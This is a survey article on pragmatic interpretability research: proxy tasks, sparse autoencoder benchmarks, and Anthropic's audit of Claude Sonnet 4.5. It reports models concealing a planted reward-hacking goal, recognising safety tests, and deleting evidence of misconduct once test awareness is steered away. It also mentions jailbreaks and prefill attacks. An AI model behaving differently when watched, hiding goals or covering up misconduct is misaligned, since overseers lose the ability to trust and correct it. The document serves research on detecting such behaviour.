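# Pragmatic Interpretability: Judging Interpretability Research by Proxy Tasks and Usefulness

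## What pragmatic interpretability proposes

Pragmatic interpretability is an approach to studying neural networks in which researchers choose projects and judge results by measured success on tasks relevant to AI safety. Its founding text is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post that eight members of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum on 1 December 2025. They were Neel Nanda, who leads the team, Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Bilal Chughtai, Callum McDougall, János Kramár and Lewis Smith. The post explains why the team gave up its earlier hope of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and how its members work now. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers take this approach.

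### Mechanistic interpretability and its tools

Engineers train a language model by specifying a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are good. Nobody writes the rules by which the model produces its answers. Anyone with access to the model can read its weights and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input, but nothing indicates what these numbers mean. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its weights and activations.

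Early results gave researchers high hopes. Chris Olah and his collaborators found neurons in image models that responded to curves. Nanda took a small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) and worked out from its weights that it used an algorithm based on Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he recalled thinking that researchers might extend this work until they understood everything important in a model. The attempt to understand a network completely, or nearly so, from its parts up is called ambitious interpretability.

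Single neurons proved to be poor units of explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The activations at one place in a model form a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers had more success studying directions in that space, since a concept often corresponds to movement along one of them. Several standard tools rely on this finding.

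A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property, for instance whether a prompt asks for something harmful. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the activations *a*, *w·a + b*, and flags the property when the result is above zero. A steering vector *v* is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from the activations while the model runs, replacing *a* with *a + αv*, to change what the model does. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, *a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …*, where almost all of the coefficients *f* are zero. The difference between this sum and the original activations is the approximation error. Researchers who use SAEs hope that the directions match human concepts. Because an SAE learns without labels, it can find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

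A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a particular unwanted property, such as a hidden goal, so that they know the right answer when they test a method on it. Many recent systems are reasoning models, which write out a readable chain of thought before they answer. White-box methods use a model's internals, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs, including any chain of thought.

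### Why the team changed course

The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping to put any activation into a readable form. They measured progress by how well an SAE reconstructed the activations at a given level of sparsity. The scores improved, but the team could not say how useful the improvement was. Perfect reconstruction would have been excellent but was never likely, and nobody knew how much error was tolerable or what a researcher could do with an SAE that had reached a given score. The team wrote that they learned far more once they tried SAEs on practical tasks, where simpler methods often did better.

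The Google DeepMind team lists other obstacles to complete reverse-engineering. Networks represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions (superposition). When a researcher disables one part, other parts compensate, which makes causal experiments harder to interpret. Current systems also generate long texts by random sampling and call outside software along the way, so a single pass through the network is only a small part of the computation to be explained. The team suspects that models have some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. It thinks interpretability's successes have come from the legible structure and that there has been little progress on the rest. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he used to see a low chance of interpretability being an incredibly big deal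 and now sees a high chance of it being a "medium big deal".

Meanwhile, models had become more interesting to study. Researchers had written for years about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, but before 2025 they had seen only minor cases of it. By late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed it strongly enough to spoil Anthropic's safety tests, until the company's researchers countered it with a steering vector. Researchers could also now study reward hacking, where a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended, in real systems. Better model organisms let them study other behaviours too.

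About a year of disappointing work on one family of tools is fairly modest evidence about what reverse-engineering could achieve in ten years, and the authors do not rely on it heavily. They grant that the ambitious programme might succeed with more time, and they think the strongest argument for the change is that the new approach looks productive. Their stated priority is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, turns out well for the world, and they want their research to pay off within about ten years. A reader who rejects both premises has less reason to adopt their approach, but they would still advise that reader to check insights against objective tasks.

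### From a safety goal to a proxy task

A pragmatic interpretability project begins with a theory of change, an explanation of how the work could help AGI go well. The researcher then uses this theory to pick a North Star, an intermediate goal that would help the world prepare for AGI. The North Star usually concerns future systems, so nobody can test it yet. The researcher therefore looks for a proxy task, an objective task on today's models where success should raise confidence that the work is making progress towards the North Star.

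One project that the team supervised, by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, illustrates the steps. The theory of change was that better control over fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) would make models safer. Sometimes the training data contain a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove, such as hints that the model is in a training environment. The North Star was to control what a model learns in that situation. For a proxy task, the researchers took data in which every example contained a misleading cue and tried to stop the model from learning it, without changing the data. Several ideas failed before they succeeded by deleting, during fine-tuning, the parts of the activations that corresponded to the unwanted concepts. Among other things, this prevented emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly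 in general.

The same theory of change can lead to different tasks. Someone who wants to catch an AI that schemes against its developers might choose finding hidden goals as their North Star, and ask colleagues to find a model organism's goal without telling them what it is. Or they might choose detecting deception, and look for naturally occurring lies, such as a model's false claim to have run tests.

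Google DeepMind's team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would change your mind about progress towards the North Star. Reconstruction scores for SAEs fail this test because the team sees no clear North Star behind them. A task can also pass at first and fail later. The team's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now" in the model's text. It would score very well on a benchmark full of admissions but miss strategic deception, which is what matters. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. The team recommends repeatedly asking how the proxy could diverge from the goal, testing on different data, and replacing the task when it no longer tracks the North Star.

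That remedy depends on judgement, and the authors admit that some problems have no decent proxy. For example, future models may reason in lists of numbers instead of words, and detecting deception in that reasoning would be very important. The team would rather wait to study this because it is so unsure what those models will look like. In other cases, researchers can make a task more realistic by adding a handicap. They can imitate studying a superhuman AI whose answers people cannot assess by not reading the current model's outputs themselves and showing them only to a weaker model.

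In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk that accompanied the post, Nanda (2025) explained why the scheme needs both an objective task and a North Star. The task protects researchers from believing false things, but they could still establish things that are true and useless, which the North Star is meant to prevent. He also said the team first looks for problems that seem critical to AGI going well, then narrows these to ones where interpretability researchers have some advantage over others, and finally to ones that can be studied with today's models.

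### Focused and exploratory projects

In a focused project, researchers choose the proxy task first and use it to guide the work, as Casademunt and Juang did. Researchers on an exploratory project follow their curiosity and use a proxy task at the end to check their findings.

The Google DeepMind team recommends some limits on exploration. It should start in a robustly useful setting, one that looks worthwhile from several angles, such as the workings of reasoning models or bad behaviour in deployed systems. Toy models, very small language models and model organisms do not qualify, because their quirks may not carry over to frontier models. The researcher sets a time limit in advance and follows their curiosity freely until then. The team's own standard is a rather aggressive two weeks. At the end, the researcher looks for an objective task that the new insight makes possible. If they cannot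 find one after real effort, the team recommends moving on to another approach or project, with at most one fixed-length extension. The team concedes that great discoveries might rarely fit a two-week schedule, and wants some fraction of the field to work without such limits.

Their fullest example comes from Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, who compared a reasoning model with the base model it was built from to find out what a model learns when developers train it to reason. At each token (a word or piece of a word) of the reasoning model's output, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions, *Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))*, which is zero when the distributions *p* and *q* are the same. The models hardly differed over most of the text. The large differences came at the start of certain sentences, especially those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning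 model went back over its earlier steps. The researchers then had the base model continue from "Wait" and found that it was decent at backtracking.

This suggested that the base model can already backtrack but is bad at judging when to do so. The timing is hard to judge because too little backtracking leaves a model stuck and too much sends it in circles. To test this hypothesis, Venhoff and Arcuschin built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model acted only as a classifier that occasionally signalled when to backtrack. A steering vector then made the base model backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

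The proxy task here, recovering that performance with as little help from the reasoning model as possible, came after the insight. Google DeepMind sees no harm in this. But a test that researchers choose after they know what they have found is weaker than one they fixed beforehand, so how much the result shows depends largely on whether it could easily have gone the other way. The team accepts this point when discussing another project, on how models represent whether they recognise a person or thing. There are many ways to find a steering vector that interferes with a model's tendency to say "I don't know". The team argues that its vector was interesting because it came from an SAE, through a search that made no reference to refusing to answer.

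The team also asks that the final check avoid interpretability terms. An SAE direction that appears to represent evaluation awareness is weak evidence. It is much better to show that steering with a vector made from test-related prompts changes how often a model resorts to blackmail.

### Method minimalism

Once researchers have a task, the rule is to try the simplest and cheapest methods first and add complexity only when they fail. The simple methods include rewording the prompt, reading the chain of thought, training a probe and steering. Another is the prefill attack, where the researcher writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. Every extra component adds another setting to tune and more places for bugs. This is most harmful on frontier models, where experiments are slow and expensive. The authors also think that interpretability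 researchers, themselves included, are biased toward elaborate techniques.

They do not object to elaborate techniques that outperform simpler ones. They welcome a new method when the standard ones have failed on a well-motivated task and the researcher has investigated why. Nanda added in the interview with 80,000 Hours that techniques that become very good often start out worse than established ones, so poor early results are not a reason to abandon a technique.

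How much comparison a project needs depends on what it contributes. To contribute a method is to claim that it is a good way to solve a certain kind of problem, and that claim means little until someone has tried simpler methods as baselines. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, describes an example from his own work. He and his colleagues built a classifier that inferred people's professions from short biographies, and used interpretability to remove the influence of gender. Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies and training an ordinary classifier worked about as well. Until someone finds a task where deletion fails and his method succeeds, he worries that the method is only a fancy form of deletion.

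A contribution to understanding is a claim about why a model behaves as it does. It needs a prediction that could have failed. If a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, then removing that direction should stop the refusals, and in an earlier paper by members of the team it did. For the hybrid reasoning model, it mattered little whether Kullback–Leibler divergence was the best available way to compare two models, although baselines helped put the hybrid's performance in context. Google DeepMind expects most contributions that matter for safety to be about method, because facts about today's models will become outdated, while evidence about which techniques work may last longer.

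### A wider field, and what the authors do not claim

The authors acknowledge that much of this work is no longer mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense. They sort research by whether it uses a model's internals and whether it aims at understanding.

| | Aims to understand or explain | Has other aims |
|---|---|---|
| **White-box methods** | Mechanistic interpretability | "Model internals", such as steering a model or monitoring it with probes |
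| **Black-box methods** | Black-box interpretability, such as reading the chain of thought | Standard machine learning |

The team used to work only on research that was mechanistic *and* interpretability, the top left cell. It now includes any work that is mechanistic *or* interpretability, excluding only work that is neither, the bottom right cell. It expanded mostly because work in both of the added cells has a good record. The team once assumed that white-box methods were inherently more rigorous, but it no longer believes this.

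The authors call reverse-engineering one bet among several and do not say it should stop, but they argue that the next researcher to enter the field would probably do more good with a proxy task. That advice assumes that too many people already work on the ambitious programme, which the authors admit is hard to tell. They also argue that ambitious work should have to show results on tasks, as all other work should, and they expect this to be controversial.

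Google DeepMind's proposal also differs from applied interpretability, where the task itself is the goal, as in building a monitor for misuse of a current product. The proposal uses a task only as evidence about a more distant goal, and a team could succeed at the task without making anything a customer would want.

### Forerunners and relatives

The authors do not claim their proposal is original. In 2023, Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that most interpretability work in the safety community was aimed at basic understanding. He wanted more engineering applications, partly because they give a good signal of whether the field is making progress.

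In December of that year, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put similar doubts to Nanda in a written dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* The sceptics wanted projects that measured usefulness directly and compared the results with other methods. They also argued against scoring explanations by how much of a model's performance they recover. On a rough estimate, an explanation that recovers less than 98% of GPT-4's performance gives you a model about as good as the older GPT-3.5, so the unexplained part could contain everything that made GPT-4 new and perhaps dangerous. Nanda replied that the important differences between the two models are probably concentrated in a few crucial places.

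Marks came closest to the eventual proposal. He feared that interpretability findings might be illusory or unimportant. To address both fears, he proposed beating other methods "in a fair fight" on a downstream task, meaning one whose goal makes no reference to interpretability, though it could be a toy task. In a follow-up, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, he advised leaving problems to standard machine learning when they are easy to detect from behaviour. The DeepMind authors describe their proxy tasks as extremely similar to his downstream tasks, with the North Star added to guard against insights that are true but unimportant.

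Orgad, Barez and colleagues have since made a related case to the wider research community in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper from May 2026. They propose judging interpretability by whether its insights guide actions towards goals outside interpretability, and they grade work on how concretely it specifies an action and how well it validates the action's benefit. They object to comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve", and ask for comparison with prompting and fine-tuning. Like the DeepMind team, they leave room for exploratory research.

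Orgad and colleagues define success more broadly than DeepMind does, however. They count gains in performance as well as safety, and they have clinicians and regulators in mind as well as AI developers. A tool that helped radiologists decide when to trust a diagnosis would fully meet their standard, but it would count under the DeepMind scheme only if it also taught researchers something about making AGI safe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the field, lists pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six orientations that researchers now follow.

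## Controlled tests of interpretability methods against simple baselines

Much of Google DeepMind's case for proxy tasks comes from its disappointing experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Before 2025, few researchers had compared SAEs with simpler methods on tasks with known answers. When such comparisons appeared that year, the simpler methods did better in most of them.

### What a reconstruction score leaves out

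Training an SAE means trading accuracy against sparsity. If *a* is the original list of activations, *â* the SAE's reconstruction of it and *f* the list of coefficients, a common form of the objective is

*L = ‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₀*

The first term is the squared approximation error. The second counts the nonzero coefficients, and *λ* sets how heavily training penalises them. Some versions penalise the sum of the coefficients' absolute values instead. An SAE that can use more directions at once will reconstruct more accurately, so researchers compared SAEs at equal sparsity.

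The team learned little from a lower but non-zero error because the score does not show what is missing. The missing part could be noise or the concept a safety researcher needs. Google DeepMind notes that larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so at least some of the missing part is meaningful.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that applying any invertible transformation to an autoencoder's coefficients, and reversing it in the decoder, leaves the reconstruction unchanged. An SAE's sparsity penalty rules out many of these alternatives, but several sparse solutions can still score about equally well while dividing the activations into different "concepts".

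In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four leading types of SAE on synthetic data built from known features. Three of the four explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. SAEs may do better on real activations, but a good reconstruction score does not guarantee that an SAE has found the right features.

### Probing with SAEs

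Google DeepMind published its own test, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activations, which gives it many ways to fit misleading cues in the training data. The team expected that a probe limited to a few SAE directions would rely on the relevant concepts and perform better on unfamiliar prompts.

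They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's safety training, and the test used jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The team also made some of the harmless prompts hard to classify, for example by asking only for the number of words in a harmful text.

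The score was AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on unfamiliar data. A probe using a single SAE direction could not fit the training set. With about 20 directions, the SAE probes did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

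Smith and colleagues also measured the effect of the SAE's approximation error by training a linear probe on its reconstructions instead of the original activations. The probe's AUROC on unfamiliar data fell by 0.048 because the reconstructions lacked information that the task needed.

This test was less favorable to SAEs than the scores suggest. The baseline scored 0.999, which left almost no room for improvement. The team had also used SAEs to clean the data. An SAE direction for question marks revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions, a cue the linear probe would presumably have learned if the team had not removed it. In hindsight, Smith and colleagues were also unsure whether even an ideal SAE should have beaten the baseline, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model. They did not think this result alone justified a change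 of course, and gave weight to similar findings elsewhere.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest of these tests. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page, and tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard probing methods improved results. For each task, they chose the best method on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. This prevents a researcher from trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happened to score best.

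With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried three conditions where they thought SAEs should help: very few examples, very unequal classes, and wrong labels. They found no meaningful average improvement in any of them. On eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, for instance by being in another language, ordinary logistic regression generalised better than SAE probes. SAEs helped expose bad labels and misleading cues, but simpler methods could do this too.

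An earlier version of the work was more favourable to SAEs. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels described the new results as "substantially more negative" and warned that reconstruction loss might be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. Engels, Rajamanoharan and Nanda all worked on the study and later signed the pragmatic proposal, so it is not fully independent support for their team's view. Google DeepMind also acknowledges a partial counterexample from Nguyen and colleagues, who found that SAEs seemed better for building classifiers of personal information, although they did worse on English-only data.

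### Steering with SAEs

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), an independent study from Stanford, compared how well methods detect a concept in a text and how well they steer a model to include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. It tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. A language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one made the overall score zero.

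The simplest white-box method, difference in means, subtracts the average activations on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources by training only a small set of added weights.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
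| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, direction chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, direction chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Much of the SAEs' failure at detection came from poor labels, which an automated system had written. When Wu and colleagues instead used labelled examples to choose the SAE direction, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, still only about level with a classifier that just counted words (0.914). Choosing the direction this way did not improve steering. The gap between detection and steering was even clearer for the linear probe, which was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAEs.

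The larger gap in the table is prompting's lead over nearly every method that edits activations. This is only limited evidence against steering, because AxBench tests behaviors that users can simply request in a prompt, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Steering matters more where a request would not work, as with evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but SAEs did no better than a simple steering vector there either.

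Later researchers argued that AxBench had used the wrong SAE directions. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguished directions that respond to a concept in the input from directions that promote it in the output, and found that few do both. When they kept only directions with a strong effect on the output, SAEs scored highest among the activation-based methods at one layer of the larger model and reached 90.7% of the best method's score at the other. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, improved on this with a different selection rule. How best to choose directions still seems to be an open problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the usual practice of taking the highest-scoring ones is suboptimal.

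The strongest reply is *Steering LLMs?* by Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), who labelled SAE directions by matching them to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts. On several forums, steering with these directions performed about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline but worse than prompting. However, they kept only the 50 best matches between a direction and a tag, so they tested concepts that the SAE already captured well. Steering may work less well for someone who needs a particular concept. Their method also relies on labelled data, which removes part of the reason for using an SAE. They call steering "controlled damage" to the model and see more use for it in research than in products.

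### Controlling what a model learns

CAFT, a concept-removal project by Casademunt and Juang, addresses a case where cleaning the data, the obvious alternative, is not possible. During fine-tuning, CAFT replaces an activation vector *a* with *a − UUᵀa*, where the columns of the matrix *U* are perpendicular unit directions that span the unwanted concepts. The model then cannot use those directions to improve its answers during training.

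An earlier idea was to leave the activations alone and delete the same directions from the gradients, which determine how training adjusts the weights. According to Google DeepMind, this did not work. Having a fixed task made it possible to discard this plausible idea and keep looking. CAFT's success is evidence that white-box methods can help when the data can't be cleaned, but a developer who can clean the data should still try that first.

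### Finding what nobody was looking for

In all these tests, researchers chose the concept in advance, which favours supervised methods. Google DeepMind thinks SAEs are most useful when researchers do not yet know what to look for. For example, researchers studying hallucination found, by accident, SAE directions that indicate whether a model recognises a person or thing.

Marks and colleagues tested this kind of discovery more objectively in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the automated graders used to train language models, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal or how it was trained. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the goal with the help of SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send prompts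 and read the answers, and did not find the goal.

The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success does not show how much the weights contributed. Google DeepMind adds that a small fraction of the data consisted of obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to searching the data by meaning instead of exact words. It is highly uncertain that this approach would work on a model whose goal had arisen by accident. Google DeepMind still regards the experiment as a good proxy for understanding, since the teams had to discover something true about the model.

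Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, ran the test on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system runs a model on real users' prompts, looks for surprising answers, and edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30.

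Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a given edit would change a given behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had changed it by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 estimated how likely each claim was to be true, either from the transcript alone or with one of three tools for reading activations. The tools were an SAE, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations), and a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which writes a description of them.

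None of the three tools improved predictions on 1,294 claims about Gemma 3. The AUROC was 0.814 with the transcript alone, 0.810 with the activation oracle, 0.808 with the NLA and 0.812 with the SAE. The tools also didn't help when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and the NLA lowered Gemini's score from 0.793 to 0.654.

The tools usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour but not the link between them. Among 479 claims where the edit mattered, the NLA's descriptions included the cause in only three. Sometimes they misled the predictor. In one case, Gemma had filled in the Twitch channel name "xqc" by copying a default value from an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor incorrectly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

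Karvonen and colleagues also question how often such tools supply ideas that nobody would have had otherwise. They took four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and gave older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, the models named the cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. These cases involved NLAs, so they are not direct evidence against SAEs. Guessing a cause is also easier once somebody has noticed the behaviour.

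The study was limited to tools that read activations without changing them, which excluded steering, because an intervention would have come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. Anyone with access to the model could also edit the prompt and check the result, so the test matters mainly as a proxy for questions where no such check exists.

### What success on a proxy can show

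The contrast between planted goals and natural behaviour is relevant to a dispute that began in the comments on Google DeepMind's post. One commenter argued that model organisms will often be better proxies than today's real problems, because future systems will differ from current ones in predictable ways. Future systems may detect that researchers are studying them, and may be scheming. Prefill attacks, for example, might work now only because models do not check for them, which researchers could test by training a model to expect such attacks.

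The post's side replied that model organisms are good for testing a narrow prediction of this kind but poor for free exploration. A real model is preferable when it offers a good proxy, because it is more realistic. The commenter largely agreed about exploration but still wanted more work on methods for using model organisms.

Karvonen and colleagues' results give some support to the preference for real behaviour. They suggest that tools succeed on narrowly fine-tuned models because the planted quirk shows up as something out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out. But those natural behaviours did not involve a model hiding a goal, so the commenter's concern about future schemers stands. A method that works on both kinds of test would be more convincing than one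 that works on only one.

Joshi and colleagues object more generally that success on a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if the evidence rules out other internal explanations that would also produce success on the proxy but failure on the real goal. A probe that scores well might detect harmful intent, or it might detect a writing style that accompanies harmful intent in the training data, in which case it would fail when the style changed. On this view, the failure of SAE probes on unfamiliar data was predictable, because the training data didn't determine which features the probes should rely on. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which explanations their evidence can distinguish, and under what assumptions.

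Google DeepMind's advice to test on different data and ask how a proxy could diverge from the goal is an informal way of doing this. The harmful-intent study followed that advice, and its linear probe passed, although no one proved that the probe had found the model's own concept. The result is good evidence for using the probe against similar jailbreaks, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe will work against a very different one. Joshi and colleagues also accept that some tasks need weaker guarantees than others, as classification does compared with editing individual facts in a model. Their objection is therefore strongest when researchers infer from a method's success how the model represents a concept, or make promises about systems they cannot yet test.

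The blogger yogesh makes the opposite objection in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), and thinks the standard is unfair to interpretability. Researchers who use a model's internals must do extra work, yet they have to compete with black-box methods that don't require it. Yogesh imagines separate scoreboards for understanding and for improving a chosen metric, and expects the metric to displace understanding. Research would then survive because it beat a baseline, whether or not it taught anyone how the model worked. Yogesh gives NLAs as an example. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description, and the description may include things that the activation does not contain.

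Leaving out the extra resources a method needs would make the comparison misleading, because a developer choosing a safety method needs those resources too. The amount varies a great deal between methods. A linear probe uses internals but takes very little compute, while an SAE takes a lot to train. Google DeepMind accepts a successful prediction, rather than a win over baselines, as the main evidence for a claim about how a model works. The hidden-goal game and the prompt-editing study both score understanding in roughly this way. The prompt-editing study also supports part of yogesh's complaint about NLAs, since it found cases where their descriptions misled the predictor.

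These replies do not fully answer the worry about which research would keep its funding. People could learn something important from a line of research long before it yields a prediction anyone can score, and a lab that funds only what beats a baseline would drop it. These experiments cannot measure how often that happens, because they compare methods that already exist.

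## Investigations of real frontier models

Karvonen and colleagues could test a claim about Gemma by editing a prompt and rerunning the model. Some of the most important questions about a frontier model cannot be checked this way. Before a company releases a model, nobody can observe how it will behave once people rely on it, and nobody has planted a goal in it for investigators to find. Researchers can still intervene on the model and measure what changes, but how much they learn depends on which other explanations they can exclude.

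### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Google DeepMind's main example comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. Anthropic's safety report on the model, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, describes 100 machine-generated scenarios, called synthetic honeypots, that tempt models to misbehave. In one, the model can delete evidence of its own misconduct during a maintenance window when nobody logs its actions. The older Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 took none, but over 80% of the time it wrote that the situation seemed to be a test.

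A team led by Jack Lindsey looked for signs of this recognition inside the model. They trained an SAE on activations from its middle layer, then compared the final model with a snapshot from early in post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. On the scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, several of the ten directions whose activity grew most were for fake or fictional content. On the honeypots, the team measured activity only while the model read the prompt, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not explain the increase.

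They also exaggerated the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. A language model assigns every possible next token a score, called a logit. The team chose tokens using the combined scores

*ℓ = ℓ_new + α(ℓ_new − ℓ_old)*

Setting *α* = 0 gives ordinary Sonnet 4.5, while *α* = 1 gives a model that magnifies how Sonnet 4.5 differs from Sonnet 4. The amplified model identified tests more often, including in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned a test. This suggested that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised a test without saying so.

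To find out whether the recognition affected behaviour, the team steered against it. They took pairs of prompts such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", recorded the activations at the last token of each, and subtracted one from the other:

*v = a(fictional) − a(real)*

While the model worked through a honeypot, they then replaced the activations *a* at every token with

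*a′ = a − αv*, where *α* > 0

This pushes the model towards treating the scenario as real. If *α* is too small, nothing happens, and if *α* is too large, the model writes nonsense. The team made four vectors from pairs of prompts and took ten more from SAE directions with labels such as "fake or suspicious content".

All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often, and some made it misbehave. Anthropic repeated the experiment on two other sets of scenarios.

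| Scenarios | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Google DeepMind summarises the result as a misalignment rate of "roughly 8%", which is the top of the range on one set of scenarios. Most of the vectors gave a rate between 1% and 5% or had no effect on misbehaviour. With eight or nine cases in 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 16%, and picking the highest of 14 results tends to overstate the effect. The experiment shows that steering could bring out some misbehaviour, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in use.

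Google DeepMind also says that the best method was a vector from a single pair of prompts, and in his talk Nanda used this to argue for simple techniques. But the audit was not a controlled comparison, because the researchers adjusted steering strengths by trial and error and scaled the two kinds of vector by different rules. In a separate experiment, another AI system led Sonnet 4.5 through longer scenarios. The vector from the fictional and real prompts above and one from the SAE stood out for increasing several kinds of concerning behaviour. The simple vector was at least competitive and took far fewer resources to make, so it makes sense to try it first.

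### Test awareness or something else

Steering might make a model misbehave by suppressing its recognition of the test, or by changing something else. Google DeepMind gives the example of a vector that also carries concepts related to misalignment. If *v = e + m*, where *e* represents recognising a test and *m* represents ethical caution, subtracting *v* removes both. The model could then misbehave even if recognising tests had never affected its behaviour. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened with Sonnet 4.5 but thinks researchers need to check for it. Anthropic considered the same possibility and could not definitively rule it out.

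Some evidence counts against it. The prompts used to make the vectors do not mention good or bad behaviour. Steering with ten random SAE directions, at the same strength as the chosen ones, produced no misaligned actions, so disruption alone is an unlikely explanation. Steering also caused no misbehaviour in the financial-crimes scenarios, where a vector that simply removed ethical caution probably would have caused some.

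Anthropic also checked whether the SAE directions mattered without steering. The team used 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot because the final model mentioned tests too often for a useful comparison. Among responses that did not mention a test, activity in these directions predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. This is consistent with test awareness restraining the model, but the activity explains only a small part of the variation.

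Other details are harder to interpret. In the maintenance-window scenario, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without writing any reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic notes that misbehaviour without steering usually includes such reasoning, and that the vector may have impaired the model's ability to reason. Google DeepMind asks whether the vectors represent fiction more than testing. A model can treat a scenario as fiction without trying to pass an evaluation.

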